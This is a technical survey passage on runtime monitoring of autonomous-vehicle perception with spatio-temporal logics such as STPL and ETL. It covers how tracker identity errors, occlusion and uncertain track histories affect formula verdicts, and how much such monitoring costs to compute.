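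The simplest check is STPL's *persistence* requirement that a new object must stay in the list for the next two frames. A track that breaks up right after it starts violates this requirement, and so does a missed detection. A related requirement is that if a car is driving towards the vehicle, the same car must have been in the previous frame, further away. Hekmatnejad and colleagues apply it to two consecutive frames from nuScenes. The annotations include a car in the later frame but omit it from the earlier one, which has no lidar points for it. The formula is false because of this real gap in the labels.

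Persistence doesn't constrain where an object is. The *self-overlap* requirement does: in each of the three frames after a car first appears, its box must overlap its first box by at least 10% of the later box's area. The formula is

$$\Box\,\forall a@x.\,\Big(\text{new}(a) \Rightarrow \Box\,\big(1 \le \mathcal{F}-x \le 3 \Rightarrow \forall b.\,(b=a \Rightarrow \text{overlap}(a,b)\ge 0.1)\big)\Big),$$

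where $\text{new}(a)$ means that $a$ was not in the previous frame, and $\mathcal{F}-x$ is the number of frames since $x$. In the six KITTI frames, the four objects in frame 0 have these overlaps with their first boxes:

| Identifier | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (car) | 100% | 94% | 89% |
| 2 (cyclist) | 91% | 79% | 88% |
| 3 (pedestrian) | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| 4 (pedestrian) | – | – | 31% |

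Objects that are new in later frames have no later box to compare. The formula is false because identifier 3 is on the wrong pedestrian in frames 1 and 2. Hekmatnejad and colleagues report that the sample satisfies the formula, which is correct for cars, the only class the English requirement covers. But the printed formula has no class guard, so it also applies to pedestrians. If the guard for new objects used "next" instead of "previous", it would select objects that are about to disappear, and the sample would satisfy the formula for every class.

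The paper presents self-overlap as a test of the camera's frame rate. Here the frame rate is high enough, so the failure indicates a tracking error. But the check can't detect every identifier switch. Between frames 3 and 4, identifier 2 moves from the cyclist to the left pedestrian, whose box lies entirely inside the cyclist's, so even a version that compared all consecutive frames would find 100% overlap.

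The *occlusion* check requires that if a high-confidence object away from the image border is missing from the next frame, another object has hidden it. Another object counts as the cause if the two boxes overlap in the current frame, or if one object's current box overlaps the other's box in the next frame.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues used this formula to check the label "largely occluded" in the KITTI tracking benchmark, and found inconsistent labels in 17 of its 21 sequences. In sequence 0008, which has 390 images, the monitor flagged frames 11, 15 and 261 in less than two seconds. In each frame, a car labelled "partly occluded" one frame earlier is labelled "largely occluded".

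These results concern human annotations, so they don't measure how well the formula catches a tracker's errors. The formula can also raise false alarms, because a hedge or a wall can hide a car without being in the list of objects. In the six-frame sample, the guard never applies, since the paper counts every object as close to the border. If the guard did apply, the formula could still miss a detector error. The detector misses the cyclist in frame 4, but the cyclist's box overlapped the left pedestrian's in frame 3. With correct identifiers, the formula would be satisfied as if the pedestrian had hidden the cyclist, because two overlapping boxes don't show who is in front.

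The table compares the three checks, assuming that each one covers every object in every frame.

| | Persistence | Self-overlap | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation in the open | detected | missed | detected |
| Missed detection in the open | detected | missed | detected |
| Swap between people far apart | missed | detected | missed |
| Swap between overlapping people | missed | missed | missed |
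| Correct data that fails the check | someone leaves the view | an object moves fast | someone steps behind a hedge |

The three checks don't catch identifier swaps between overlapping people, and trackers make most of their switches when people touch or hide one another. Passing all three is therefore weak evidence that the identifiers are right.

### Overlapping boxes instead of identifiers

Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest that engineers who can't rely on unique identifiers replace $a = b$ with a geometric test: the two boxes overlap and the classes match. If $\varphi$ is the condition to check, their template is

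$$\Box\,\forall a@x.\,\Diamond\,\exists b.\,\big((\text{boxes overlap} \wedge C(a)=C(b)) \Rightarrow \varphi\big).$$

This formula has the "some… if" trap, so any object of another class, or in another part of the image, makes it true. It is even weaker than the version with identifiers, because a lone pedestrian can satisfy it by walking out of their own earlier box, whatever $\varphi$ requires.

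A usable version compares consecutive frames and uses "every… if":

$$\Box\,\forall a@x.\,\bigcirc_w\,\forall b.\,\big((\text{boxes overlap} \wedge C(a)=C(b)) \Rightarrow \varphi\big),$$

where $\bigcirc_w$ is the weak "next". If $\varphi$ uses only the stored attributes of $a$ and the current ones of $b$, this is a per-frame formula. By the relabelling result, the tracker's identifiers then can't affect the verdict.

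On the KITTI sample, the geometric test does better than the printed identifiers. Excluding the parked car and the doubtful one, the detector finds the same road user in two consecutive frames in eight cases. The identifiers link four of these correctly and also make four links between different people. The geometric test, which requires overlap and matching classes, links six correctly and makes one wrong link. Both misses and the wrong link occur because the classifier labels the cyclist a pedestrian in frame 2. The cyclist's box in that frame therefore doesn't match the cyclist's boxes in frames 1 and 3, but does match the left pedestrian's box in frame 3.

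The class condition also makes some requirements impossible to express. "No object changes class" becomes "if two boxes overlap and have the same class, they have the same class", which is always true. Without the class condition, the formula fails whenever a cyclist rides past a pedestrian and their boxes overlap.

At low frame rates, the boxes stop overlapping. A pedestrian half a metre wide who walks across the view at 1.4 metres per second leaves their old box after 0.36 seconds, so the half-second frames of the invented stream are too far apart. "Every… if" would then check nothing, and "some… and" would report a violation for everyone who walks. Camera movement reduces the overlap further. In the KITTI sample, only 24% of the right pedestrian's box in frame 3 overlaps their box in frame 0, which is 0.12 seconds earlier.

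In crowds, matching boxes by overlap produces too many matches. Suppose a formula requires that no pedestrian's distance change by more than 1 metre between frames, and two people cross in the image, one 6 metres away and the other 12. Their boxes overlap, so the formula compares 6 with 12 and wrongly reports a jump. Testing for overlap between 3D boxes would avoid this false alarm, but not one caused by two people brushing past each other. Once they have separated, no overlap test can determine which of them came from the left.

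### Regions and counts

Some requirements are about places rather than individuals. Let $O_t$ be the ground that pedestrians' boxes cover in frame $t$, and let $Z$ be the zone within 5 metres of the vehicle. The 5-metre rule is then

$$\Box\,(O_t \cap Z = \varnothing),$$

with distance measured to the nearest point of the box. Identifiers play no part in it. Duplicate tracks can't change the verdict either, because two identical boxes cover the same ground as one. If the rule covers every kind of obstacle, a monitor could even evaluate it on a lidar map of occupied cells, without separating the cells into objects.

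In *A spatial logic with time and quantifiers*, Bussi, Ciancia and Gadducci use the video game Pac-Man to show why a logic whose formulas describe pixels sometimes needs a way to identify individual objects. Without naming any character, a formula can express that a ghost is about to catch Pac-Man by finding yellow pixels connected through other yellow pixels to a ghost. But colour isn't enough to express "this orange ghost will later be caught", because ghosts turn blue before Pac-Man can catch them. "There is an orange ghost now, and later Pac-Man touches a blue one" may describe two different ghosts. Bussi and colleagues therefore add variables to the logic and assume that each ghost has a unique label in the data from its appearance until its capture. In real video, a tracker would have to supply that label.

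Counting objects within one frame doesn't require identities. "At most three people are on the crossing" means that no frame contains four different detections there, though a duplicate track can cause a false alarm. If three people are on the crossing in one frame and three in a later one, the counts don't show whether they are the same people.

A count can still give a stricter substitute. "Everyone leaves the crossing within 8 seconds" follows from "the crossing is empty at some point in every 8 seconds":

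$$\Box\,\Diamond_{[0,8]}\,\neg\exists b.\,\text{on}(b).$$

A formula can avoid using a tracker by requiring the crossing to become empty, since anyone on it now must have left by then. On a busy street, this formula fails even when each person crosses in 5 seconds, because new people keep stepping onto the crossing before it empties.

### Staying clear and yielding

A "stays clear" rule can always be written without identities, though the new version may be stricter than the original. Without a class guard, the "stays clear once seen" formula is already equivalent to a per-frame one. If the rule covers only objects that were once classed as pedestrians, the engineer can drop the class condition and accept alarms for parked cars. The rule for people who have been visible for 2 seconds can be extended to everyone, which removes the need for a tracker but no longer allows the vehicle time to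 react.

"Yield to whoever arrived first" has no such version. Suppose a van and a car meet at an intersection with stop signs, and a lorry blocks the view of the north stop line for a few seconds:

| Time | North stop line | East stop line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | van | – |
| 2 s | van | car |
| 4 s | hidden by the lorry | car |
| 7 s | van | car |
| 8 s | van | car drives off |

If the van at 7 seconds is the one that arrived first, the car has failed to yield. If the first van drove off while hidden behind the lorry and another just like it pulled up, the car was next in line and did nothing wrong. The detections are the same in both cases, and only the identifiers differ. Any per-frame formula therefore has the same truth value in both cases and cannot express the rule.

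An engineer could refer to the stop line instead of the vehicle waiting at it. The rule would then be that the car must wait as long as the north line has been continuously occupied since before the car arrived. This works if the line stays in view and the frames are close enough together to show one vehicle replacing another. Using a stricter rule, as for "stays clear", would not work here, because "nobody drives off while another vehicle is waiting" would prevent even the first vehicle to arrive from going.

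### A lost object as a set of possible positions

When a pedestrian disappears behind a van, the monitor can keep track of everywhere the pedestrian might be. van der Ploeg, Nyberg and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark*, do this for hidden road users on a grid. At the start, every cell that the sensors can't confirm as free may contain someone, provided that such a road user is allowed there. At each later step the program does three things:

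1. It grows the set by the furthest distance that a road user can move in one step. For pedestrians it grows in all directions, and for vehicles only in the driving direction of the lane.
2. It removes cells outside the permitted area, such as a lane for vehicles.
3. It removes the cells that the sensors now show to be free.

Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, also let a visible road user join the hidden set on leaving the field of view. If $S_{k-1}$ holds the positions of the road users visible one step earlier, $D$ the possible movements in one step, $A$ the permitted area and $F_k$ the visibly free space, the two ideas combine to give

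$$H_k = \big(((H_{k-1} \cup S_{k-1}) \oplus D) \cap A\big) \setminus F_k.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means adding every possible movement to every position. Both papers use such sets to plan a vehicle's motion, but a monitor can also use them by requiring that no detection and no position in $H_k$ lies within 5 metres.

Suppose a parked van hides a strip of pavement 6 metres long, whose nearest point is 7 metres from the vehicle. A pedestrian who can move at 2 metres per second steps behind one end. After one second they may be anywhere in the first 2 metres of the strip, and after three seconds anywhere in the strip. The set of possible positions then stops growing, because the sensors detect that the ground at both ends is free. The requirement holds while the vehicle stands still. If the vehicle moves forward until the strip is 4 metres away, the requirement fails unless the new viewpoint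 shows that the nearest part is empty.

Nobody has to recognise the pedestrian when they reappear, because any visible person must stay clear. The set also includes people who were never in the list, such as the child behind the parked van. According to Nyberg and colleagues, in February 2024 a Waymo vehicle in San Francisco hit a cyclist who had been hidden by a delivery truck.

The strict requirement raises many alarms because it fails whenever any unseen pavement lies within 5 metres, which is most of the time on a street with parked cars. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), which presents an earlier method for planning safely around hidden obstacles, suggested tracking the hidden areas over time to narrow down what they might contain. Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026), in *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion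 Regions*, measured how much this helps in eight scenes from Waymo data. They generated possible hidden road users, traced each one's movements backwards and discarded those that would have had to pass through visibly free space. With 20 frames of history instead of one, 18% fewer possible vehicles and 22% fewer possible pedestrians remained.

The method also depends on a correct map of free space. Tan and colleagues count visible ground as free if no detection covers it. If the detector misses a pedestrian in plain view, the program therefore counts the ground they are standing on as free and deletes their position from the set. Nyberg and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming perfect detection and tracking within the line of sight. Free space measured directly by lidar would be a better basis for a monitor.

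Keeping a separate set for each lost person requires the monitor to track identity again. If two people disappear 6 metres apart and can each move at 2 metres per second, their sets may meet after 1.5 seconds. If one person then steps back into view, the monitor can't determine which set to delete. A single shared set removes the need to choose and is enough to check "stays clear". It isn't enough for the van at the stop line, because it shows only that the first van may still be there.

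### Comparing whole images

Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, do without a list of objects altogether. Their logic, ETL, works on *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a neural network computes from an image so that similar scenes get similar numbers. The engineer supplies reference images of a situation, such as a robot gripper that isn't holding anything. If $z_t$ is the embedding of the current image and $G$ contains those of the reference images, a typical basic condition is

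$$\min_{g \in G}\,d(z_t, g) \le \varepsilon,$$

which means that the current image is close enough to at least one reference image. ETL combines such conditions with "not", "and" and "until", from which "always" and "eventually" follow. In one of the paper's examples, the distances to "not holding" over four frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the threshold is 0.409. "Always not holding" therefore fails in the fourth frame, when the gripper has grasped the object.

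The results depend on $\varepsilon$. One method picks the value with the best F1 on labelled examples. The other uses conformal prediction to limit missed events, but not false alarms. At the 10% error level used in the experiments, this second method guarantees at least a 90% chance of detecting every frame in which the condition really holds in a new recording, if that recording is comparable to the calibration data.

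The first test of ETL used a simulated car that drives between corners of a square. For "the car has reached the goal", the F1-based threshold gave a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.83, while the conformal threshold gave 0.79 and 0.93. For "the car is near the obstacle", the conformal threshold didn't improve recall, which was 0.92, compared with 0.94 for the F1-based threshold. With either threshold, ETL identified the order of two goals correctly in every test run.

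On three simulated robot-arm tasks, ETL had an average F1 of 0.82, against 0.79 and 0.75 for two other methods based on embeddings. Its scores ranged from 0.96 for picking up and placing an object to 0.59 for sorting blocks. On five real recordings from the robot dataset DROID, it averaged 0.81 and got the order of the steps right in four. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model from 2024, averaged 0.39 and did so in two.

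In a further test on 15 DROID recordings, ETL found the order "hold, then release" in all of them, but it was practically certain to find a "release" after any "hold". The condition for "release" had a precision of 0.16, a recall of 1.00 and agreed with the correct labels in only 16% of frames, which means it was true in almost every frame. Kapoor and colleagues explain that an open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just let go.

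Because ETL has no identifiers, a tracker can't change its verdicts. It also has no object variables or quantifiers, so an engineer can write "never enter a scene like this one", with a picture of a pedestrian close to the bumper, but not "every pedestrian stays at least 5 metres away". Each embedding describes the whole image, so a second pedestrian or a different background may change the distance between embeddings as much as the first pedestrian's position does. ETL can order events but can't require them to involve the same individual. If a robot picks up one cup and a second, identical cup later stands on the shelf, "a cup in the gripper, then a cup on the shelf" is true even if the robot dropped the first cup.

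## Checking a formula when identity is uncertain

A rule such as "yield to whoever arrived first" needs identities, and a tracker can't always supply them. SORT and similar trackers choose one assignment in each frame and don't report how close the choice was. If a tracker kept the alternatives, a monitor could evaluate the formula on each one. A *history* is an alternative that covers the whole stream and specifies which detections belong to which object, and roughly where each object was when the detector missed it.

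### Which trackers keep whole histories

*Multiple-hypothesis tracking* (MHT) postpones the choice between possible assignments. *Randomized Multiple Model Multiple Hypothesis Tracking* (2021) describes it as a search for the most probable assignments over a sliding window of consecutive frames. Williams (2012), in *Marginal multi-Bernoulli filters*, outlines a common version in which the tracker keeps a tree of alternatives for each track. MHT normally outputs only the best combination, so a monitor needs access to the trees to check a formula against the alternatives. If the window is 3 seconds long, MHT has already chosen an assignment for a mix-up that happened 4 seconds ago.

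*Joint probabilistic data association* (JPDA) considers every possible matching in a frame and computes the probability that each detection belongs to each track. It then moves each track to a weighted average of the detections, which discards the alternatives. Suppose two people stand 2 and 6 metres along the kerb, and each track is equally likely to belong to either person. Both tracks then move towards the 4-metre point, where nobody is standing. Williams (2011), in *Graphical model approximations of random finite set filters*, calls this track coalescence and describes a way to resolve it.

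*Labelled random finite sets* treat the whole collection of objects as one uncertain quantity. *An Overview of Multi-Object Estimation via Labeled Random Finite Set* (Vo, Vo and colleagues, 2024) gives each object a permanent label consisting of the time it appeared and an index. Each hypothesis has a weight and specifies which labels exist and which detections belong to them. In the "multi-scan" version, each hypothesis is a whole history covering all the frames. A version that needs less computation describes only the current frame.

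| Tracker | What it keeps | Whole histories? |
|---|---|---|
| SORT | one assignment | one, with no alternatives |
| MHT | trees of alternatives | within the window |
| JPDA | match probabilities for each frame | no |
| Labelled sets, current frame | weighted sets of objects | no |
| Labelled sets, multi-scan | weighted histories | yes |

Vo and colleagues write that the standard labelled model doesn't cover occlusion or merged detections, and that its objects never return after leaving. These cases matter on a road and need extended models.

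*Efficient Data Association and Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Object Tracking* (2020) presents another tracker that represents uncertainty about assignments and paths jointly. According to the paper, few trackers represent this uncertainty explicitly, and even fewer make it available to later tasks.

*ARC-SORT* (Adari, 2026) keeps alternative identity assignments only for pairs of tracks it flags as ambiguous, meaning that swapping their detections would barely lower the matching score. The tracker stores how both people looked beforehand, compares this with how they look later, and swaps their identifiers at most once, 30 frames after the last ambiguous frame. Adari counted 640 ambiguous episodes in 25 DanceTrack videos and 135 in 45 sports videos, with a median length of one frame. The method raised HOTA by 1.0 point on both test sets.

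ARC-SORT doesn't correct the frames it has already output, so a formula checked live may still use the wrong identifier for 30 frames or more. If the monitor had access to the list of open episodes, it could withhold verdicts about the two people in each episode until the tracker resolves it.

### Two people cross behind a van

Person 1 steps onto a pedestrian crossing at 0 seconds and person 2 at 1 second. A van hides both between seconds 3 and 4. Two people, A and B, then come back into view. A leaves the crossing at 6 seconds, and B is still on it at 10. The tracker gives a weight of 0.2 to the history in which the identifiers were swapped behind the van.

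| History | Weight | Person 1 on the crossing | Person 2 on the crossing | "The person who entered first leaves within 8 s" | "Everyone leaves within 8 s" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 is A, 2 is B | 0.8 | 0–6 s | 1–10 s or longer | true | false |
| 1 is B, 2 is A | 0.2 | 0–10 s or longer | 1–6 s | false | false |

The *probability of a formula* is the total weight of the histories in which it is true. If $w_h$ is the weight of history $h$, and the weights sum to 1, then

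$$P(\varphi) = \sum_{h\,:\,\varphi \text{ is true in } h} w_h.$$

"The person who entered first leaves within 8 seconds" therefore has a probability of 0.8. If the two weights were swapped, so that person 1 was more likely to be B, the probability would be 0.2. "Everyone leaves within 8 seconds" has a probability of 0 in both cases, because B has been on the crossing for at least 9 seconds. A tracker that outputs only the most likely history still gives the correct result for "everyone", but for the person who entered first it gives "true" instead of a probability of 0.8.

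The histories must also cover the second when both people are hidden behind the van. The crossing formula used earlier counts an undetected person as having left, so both people would satisfy it at 3 seconds if the monitor used raw detections. A labelled hypothesis still includes an undetected object, with a predicted position, so the monitor can still evaluate "on the crossing".

Vo and colleagues define a more general quantity, the average of any function over all possible sets of trajectories. A formula's truth value, 1 or 0, is one such function. One of their examples is the probability that certain customers in an imaginary shop stay within 2 metres of each other over time. That condition is close to a formula about two objects, though they don't discuss temporal logic.

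New evidence changes the weights. Suppose B turns towards the camera at 12 seconds, and the jacket now in view is nine times as likely if B is person 1 as if B is not. The weights, previously 0.8 and 0.2, are now in the ratio $0.8 \times 1 : 0.2 \times 9$, so the probability that the first person left in time falls to 0.31. A live monitor may therefore have to revise its verdict about an event that happened six seconds earlier.

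### Why separate probabilities don't suffice

Suppose the tracker reports only that person 1 has left the crossing with probability 0.8 and person 2 with probability 0.2. If the monitor treats these as independent and multiplies them, it gets a 16% chance that both have left. But B is visible on the crossing, so the correct probability is 0.

With two people, the monitor could fix this by requiring that A and B be different people, but that isn't enough with three objects. For example, three identical shuttle buses circle a single-lane loop with three stops, and fog hides them for a while. When it clears, there is one bus at each stop. The tracker doesn't know how far round the buses have gone, so each bus has a one-in-three chance of being at each stop. But no bus can overtake another, so "Bus 2 is still the next one behind bus 1" is certain to be true.

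Now suppose the buses could overtake each other and all six orders are equally likely. Each bus again has a one-in-three chance of being at each stop, but the formula's probability is only one half. The separate probabilities are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to determine the formula's probability.

Storing every order soon becomes impractical. *State-Space Abstractions for Probabilistic Inference* (2018) notes that there are $n!$ ways to assign $n$ identities to $n$ tracks, or more than 3.6 million for ten. It describes a compact alternative that stores one number for each track-identity pair, but this can't represent the buses that never overtake.

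The same problem arises for a single person at two times. Suppose that A is near the vehicle at 5 seconds but not at 7, and B is near it at 7 but not at 5. "Person 1 is near the vehicle at both times" is false in both histories, so its probability is 0, but multiplying the probabilities for the two frames gives $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. Evaluating a cross-frame formula therefore requires weights for whole histories, even if the formula follows only one person.

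### True, false or undecided

A monitor can also work without the weights. In Bollig (2026, *Runtime Verification*), a monitor outputs "true" if the observer knows that the formula holds, "false" if the observer knows that it doesn't, and "?" otherwise. The observer knows something if it holds in every system run that fits the observations. For tracking, the monitor would output "true" if the formula holds in all the histories, "false" if it holds in none, and "?" if it holds in only some.

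In the next table, "open" means that the history so far doesn't determine whether the formula is true. Each cell gives the result if person 1 is A, followed by the result if person 1 is B.

| Time | First person leaves within 8 s | Verdict | Everyone leaves within 8 s | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | open, open | undecided | open, open | undecided |
| 7 s | true, open | undecided | open, open | undecided |
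| 8.5 s | true, false | undecided | open, false | undecided |
| 10 s | true, false | undecided | false, false | false |

Waiting is enough to decide the formula about "everyone", but the formula about the first person stays undecided even after the recording ends, unless new evidence rules out one of the histories.

A single unlikely history can keep a formula undecided, so engineers may prefer to ignore histories below some small weight. Trackers already discard these to save memory, and Vo and colleagues show that dropping the lightest ones minimises the error. Suppose the remaining histories have a total weight of 0.95, and the formula is true in histories with a total weight of 0.90. Its probability is then between 0.90 and 0.95. Even a formula that is true in every remaining history isn't certain, because it may be false in the ones the tracker dropped.

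How a vehicle should treat "undecided" depends on how it uses the formula. It should treat "undecided" as "not yet" when the formula determines whether it may drive on after the first person has left, and as "yes" when the formula determines whether it must brake for someone in its path. It can also look for more evidence, such as by waiting until a hidden person comes into view, or switch to a stricter rule that needs no identities, such as waiting until the crossing is empty. At a junction with stop signs, two cautious vehicles that are each unsure which arrived first may both wait indefinitely, so they need a tie-break. In offline testing, an engineer can set undecided cases aside for a person to review instead of counting them as passes.

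The vision-based monitor of Hoxha and colleagues outputs "safe" or "uncertain", depending on a lower bound for quantities such as clearance. In the Waymo test data, the vehicle always had enough clearance in front and on both sides. The better of two versions of the monitor output "safe" in 77% of time steps, so the "uncertain" outputs in the other 23% were unnecessarily cautious.

### Explaining why a track broke

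A tracker can also narrow down the histories by inferring why an object disappeared. *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan, 2020) does this with *abduction*, which means inferring the best explanation for an observation. Its program predicts each track's box and then searches over every way to continue, pause, resume or end the tracks. Each pause must be explained either by the detector missing the object or by the object being behind another one, which is possible only if their predicted boxes overlap. The program then chooses the option with the best overlap between predictions and detections, while avoiding unnecessary starts and ends of tracks.

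In one video, a car passes behind a bus in frame 235 and reappears in frame 268. The program pauses the car's track (track 13), records that it is behind the bus (track 12), and resumes it when the car reappears. In another video, the program predicts when and where a hidden car will reappear. A further rule can then warn the vehicle to slow down if the car is predicted to reappear in front of it.

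The researchers compared tracking with and without these explanations:

| Dataset | Identity switches | Fragmentations | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, cars | 1,097 → 165 | 1,440 → 490 | 785 → 1,311 |
| KITTI, pedestrians | 539 → 115 | 833 → 444 | 1,261 → 1,899 |
| MOT17 | 779 → 800 | 741 → 904 | 4,877 → 5,195 |
| MOT20 | 36,560 → 17,658 | 39,874 → 38,346 | 5,271 → 4,120 |

The improvement was large on KITTI's driving videos, but on MOT17 both kinds of identity error increased slightly. The extra false positives on KITTI may come from tracks that the program continues in the wrong place. The method ran at 34 frames per second on KITTI, but in a synthetic test it slowed to 16 with 20 tracks and 2 with 50.

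The reason a person disappears is itself useful to a monitor, because someone behind a van may still be on the crossing, whereas someone who has walked out of view is not. But the program keeps only one explanation per frame and doesn't compare appearances. If one white car turns off behind the bus and another emerges, the program may give the second car the first one's track. The type of solver it uses can list every permitted explanation, so a monitor could evaluate a formula on each one and return "undecided" when the results differ. Suchan and colleagues don't do this.

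### Recent work on noisy observations

Several works from 2026 deal with monitoring under uncertainty about things other than identity. *SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) presents a tool for requirements such as "the probability of keeping a safe distance for ten seconds must exceed 0.99". The tool learns a sensor's noise from pairs of true and measured values. It then generates many possible signals around the readings and counts how many satisfy the formula.

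A swap behind a van exchanges two people's signals from one moment on, so it isn't noise of this kind. The counting would still work if the tool drew whole histories according to their weights. By the bound that Quansah and Bonnah use, 738 independent samples give an estimate within 0.05 of the probability implied by the tracker's weights, with 95% confidence, though those weights may be wrong.

In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) study observations that arrive twice, get lost, change order or become corrupted. One question behind this research is which properties are immune to a given kind of error. The relabelling result shows that per-frame formulas are immune to identity errors. The framework has no variables for objects. An engineer could describe a swap as corruption of every later frame, but unrestricted corruption would also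 allow frames in which the crossing is empty. "Everyone leaves within 8 seconds" would then be undecided, although it is false in both histories.

In Bollig's notes, the uncertainty is about events the observer can't see. For Hoxha and colleagues, it is about physical quantities such as clearance, and for Kapoor and colleagues, it is about whether an image matches a reference. None of these five works treats an object's identity as the uncertain quantity.

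## The computational cost of quantifying over objects

A monitor that evaluates a formula on 50 possible histories does 50 times the work of a single evaluation. The amount of work in one evaluation depends largely on the object quantifiers. For each quantifier, the monitor tries every object in the frame, and it repeats this for every assignment of objects to the outer quantifiers. With $n$ objects per frame and $k$ nested object variables, there are up to $n^k$ combinations, called *bindings*.

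Freeze variables add a choice of frame. If each variable can independently take its value from any of $T$ frames, it has up to $nT$ possible values, so there are up to $(nT)^k$ bindings. The table uses 20 objects per frame and 200 frames, which is 8 seconds of video at 25 frames per second.

| Nested object variables | Example | Bindings within one frame | Bindings across 200 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
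| 1 | every pedestrian is at least 5 m away | 20 | 4,000 |
| 2 | no two cars overlap | 400 | 16 million |
| 3 | no car is between two pedestrians | 8,000 | 64 billion |

A monitor can often skip most of these combinations. In "for every $b$, if $b = a$, then…", at most 20 of the 400 pairs have matching identifiers, and a program could look up $b$ directly instead of trying all 20 objects for each $a$. Hekmatnejad and colleagues' pseudocode for STPL tries every combination. If the engineer replaces $b = a$ with a test for overlapping boxes, the program can no longer look up $b$ this way, so avoiding tracked identifiers can make monitoring slower.

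### Why monitoring full STPL is PSPACE-hard

PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. A problem is PSPACE-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, and no PSPACE-hard problem has a known polynomial-time algorithm. Monitoring STPL is PSPACE-hard because STPL contains Timed Propositional Temporal Logic (TPTL), and monitoring TPTL was already known to be PSPACE-hard. *An Efficient Algorithm for Monitoring Practical TPTL Specifications* (2016) explains that the proof for TPTL translates quantified Boolean formulas, such as "for every $p$ there is a $q$ such that $p$ and $q$ differ", into formulas with time variables. Deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true is a standard PSPACE-hard problem.

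STPL's object quantifiers allow an even simpler translation. Take a stream with a single frame that contains one car and one pedestrian, and let "car" stand for true and "pedestrian" for false. The Boolean formula above becomes

$$\forall a.\,\exists b.\,\neg(C(a) = C(b)).$$

Any other quantified Boolean formula translates in the same way, with $C(a) = \text{car}$ in place of $p$. A fast monitor for all STPL formulas would therefore also solve all quantified Boolean formulas quickly. The difficulty arises even without tracking, since the stream has only one frame. Its two objects can be bound to 30 nested variables in more than a billion ways.

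*Path Checking for MTL and TPTL over Data Words* (2014) proves that polynomial memory is also enough for TPTL. A monitor can try the bindings one at a time, storing only the current one, but this may take a very long time.

These results concern formulas of any length. If the formula is fixed and only the recording grows, $k$ is constant and $(nT)^k$ is polynomial in $nT$. It can still be large, as with the 64 billion bindings.

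### The fragment and its monitor

Hekmatnejad and colleagues define a fragment of STPL that they call *almost arbitrarily nested* (AAN). In an AAN formula, no time or object variable appears inside the scope of another freeze operator. The formula for "no object changes class" is in the fragment because it freezes only once:

$$\Box\,\forall a@x.\,\Box\,\forall b.\,(a = b \Rightarrow C(a) = C(b)).$$

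One of the paper's examples of a formula outside the fragment compares confidences from three different frames:

$$\Box\,\forall a@x.\,\bigcirc\,\forall b@y.\,\bigcirc\,\Box\,\forall c.\,\big(P(c) > P(a) \wedge P(c) < P(b)\big).$$

Here $a$ appears inside the scope of $@y$. Sometimes an engineer can bring a formula into the fragment by moving a freeze operator inwards. For example, "from one second after the start, $\varphi$ always occurs within the next two seconds" has these two versions:

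$$x.\,\Box\,y.\,\big(\tau - x > 1 \Rightarrow \Diamond(\tau - y \le 2 \wedge \varphi)\big), \qquad x.\,\Box\,\big(\tau - x > 1 \Rightarrow y.\,\Diamond(\tau - y \le 2 \wedge \varphi)\big).$$

They mean the same, but only the second is AAN, provided that $\varphi$ doesn't use $x$ or $y$.

The monitor uses *dynamic programming*, which means storing the results for small parts of a problem and reusing them for larger parts. It works as follows:

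1. It splits the formula at its freeze operators and starts with the innermost part.
2. It freezes that part's variable at some frame $t$.
3. It goes backwards from the last frame to $t$. In each frame it computes the value of every subformula from its smaller parts and from the values in the following frame. The monitor does this for every binding, so with five objects and three nested variables its table has $5^3 = 125$ entries.
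4. It stores the result for $t$ and repeats the process for every other frame. The next larger part of the formula then uses these results like any other true-or-false condition.

The monitor can store one result per frame because, in an AAN formula, the result depends only on $t$. If the inner part also used an outer frozen variable, the monitor would need a separate result for every pair of frames. With 200 frames, the monitor takes 20,100 steps for each binding and subformula with one freeze variable and 40,200 with two independent ones, but would take about 1.35 million with two dependent ones.

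For a formula $\varphi$ without operations on regions, with $V$ freeze variables and $|\varphi|$ subformulas, the monitor's running time is at most proportional to

$$n^k \times V \times |\varphi| \times T^2.$$

Operations on regions add further factors to the computational complexity. If the monitor stores each region as a list of rectangles, the lists can grow exponentially. Quadtrees, which divide the image into ever smaller squares, avoid this growth at a fixed resolution.

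Hekmatnejad and colleagues describe the AAN fragment as monitorable in polynomial time, but this is true only if the number of nested object variables is bounded. The formulas about one car and one pedestrian have no freeze operators, so they are all AAN, yet monitoring them is PSPACE-hard. The bound isn't a severe restriction in practice, because the paper's examples use at most four or five object variables.

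### Measured run times

Hekmatnejad and colleagues timed their monitor on recordings from the BDD dashcam collection, using an Intel Core i7-8550U laptop processor. The recordings had at most 20 to 24 objects in a frame.

| Formula | Object variables | Freeze variables | 25 frames | 100 frames | 200 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars keep a fixed position, comparing boxes by identifier | 2 | 1 | 1.25 s | 16.3 s | 63.5 s |
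| Cars keep a fixed position, comparing the intersection and union of boxes | 1 | 0 | 0.006 s | 0.12 s | 0.18 s |
| A vanished object was hidden, tested by overlap | 3 | 1 | 2.23 s | 16.1 s | 46.9 s |
| A vanished object was hidden, tested by distance | 3 | 1 | 1.16 s | 10.4 s | 33.7 s |

The first two rows express the same requirement, but at 200 frames the first takes about 360 times as long because its freeze variable makes the monitor start again from every frame. In the first row, doubling the recording from 100 to 200 frames roughly quadruples the time, as expected from the factor $T^2$.

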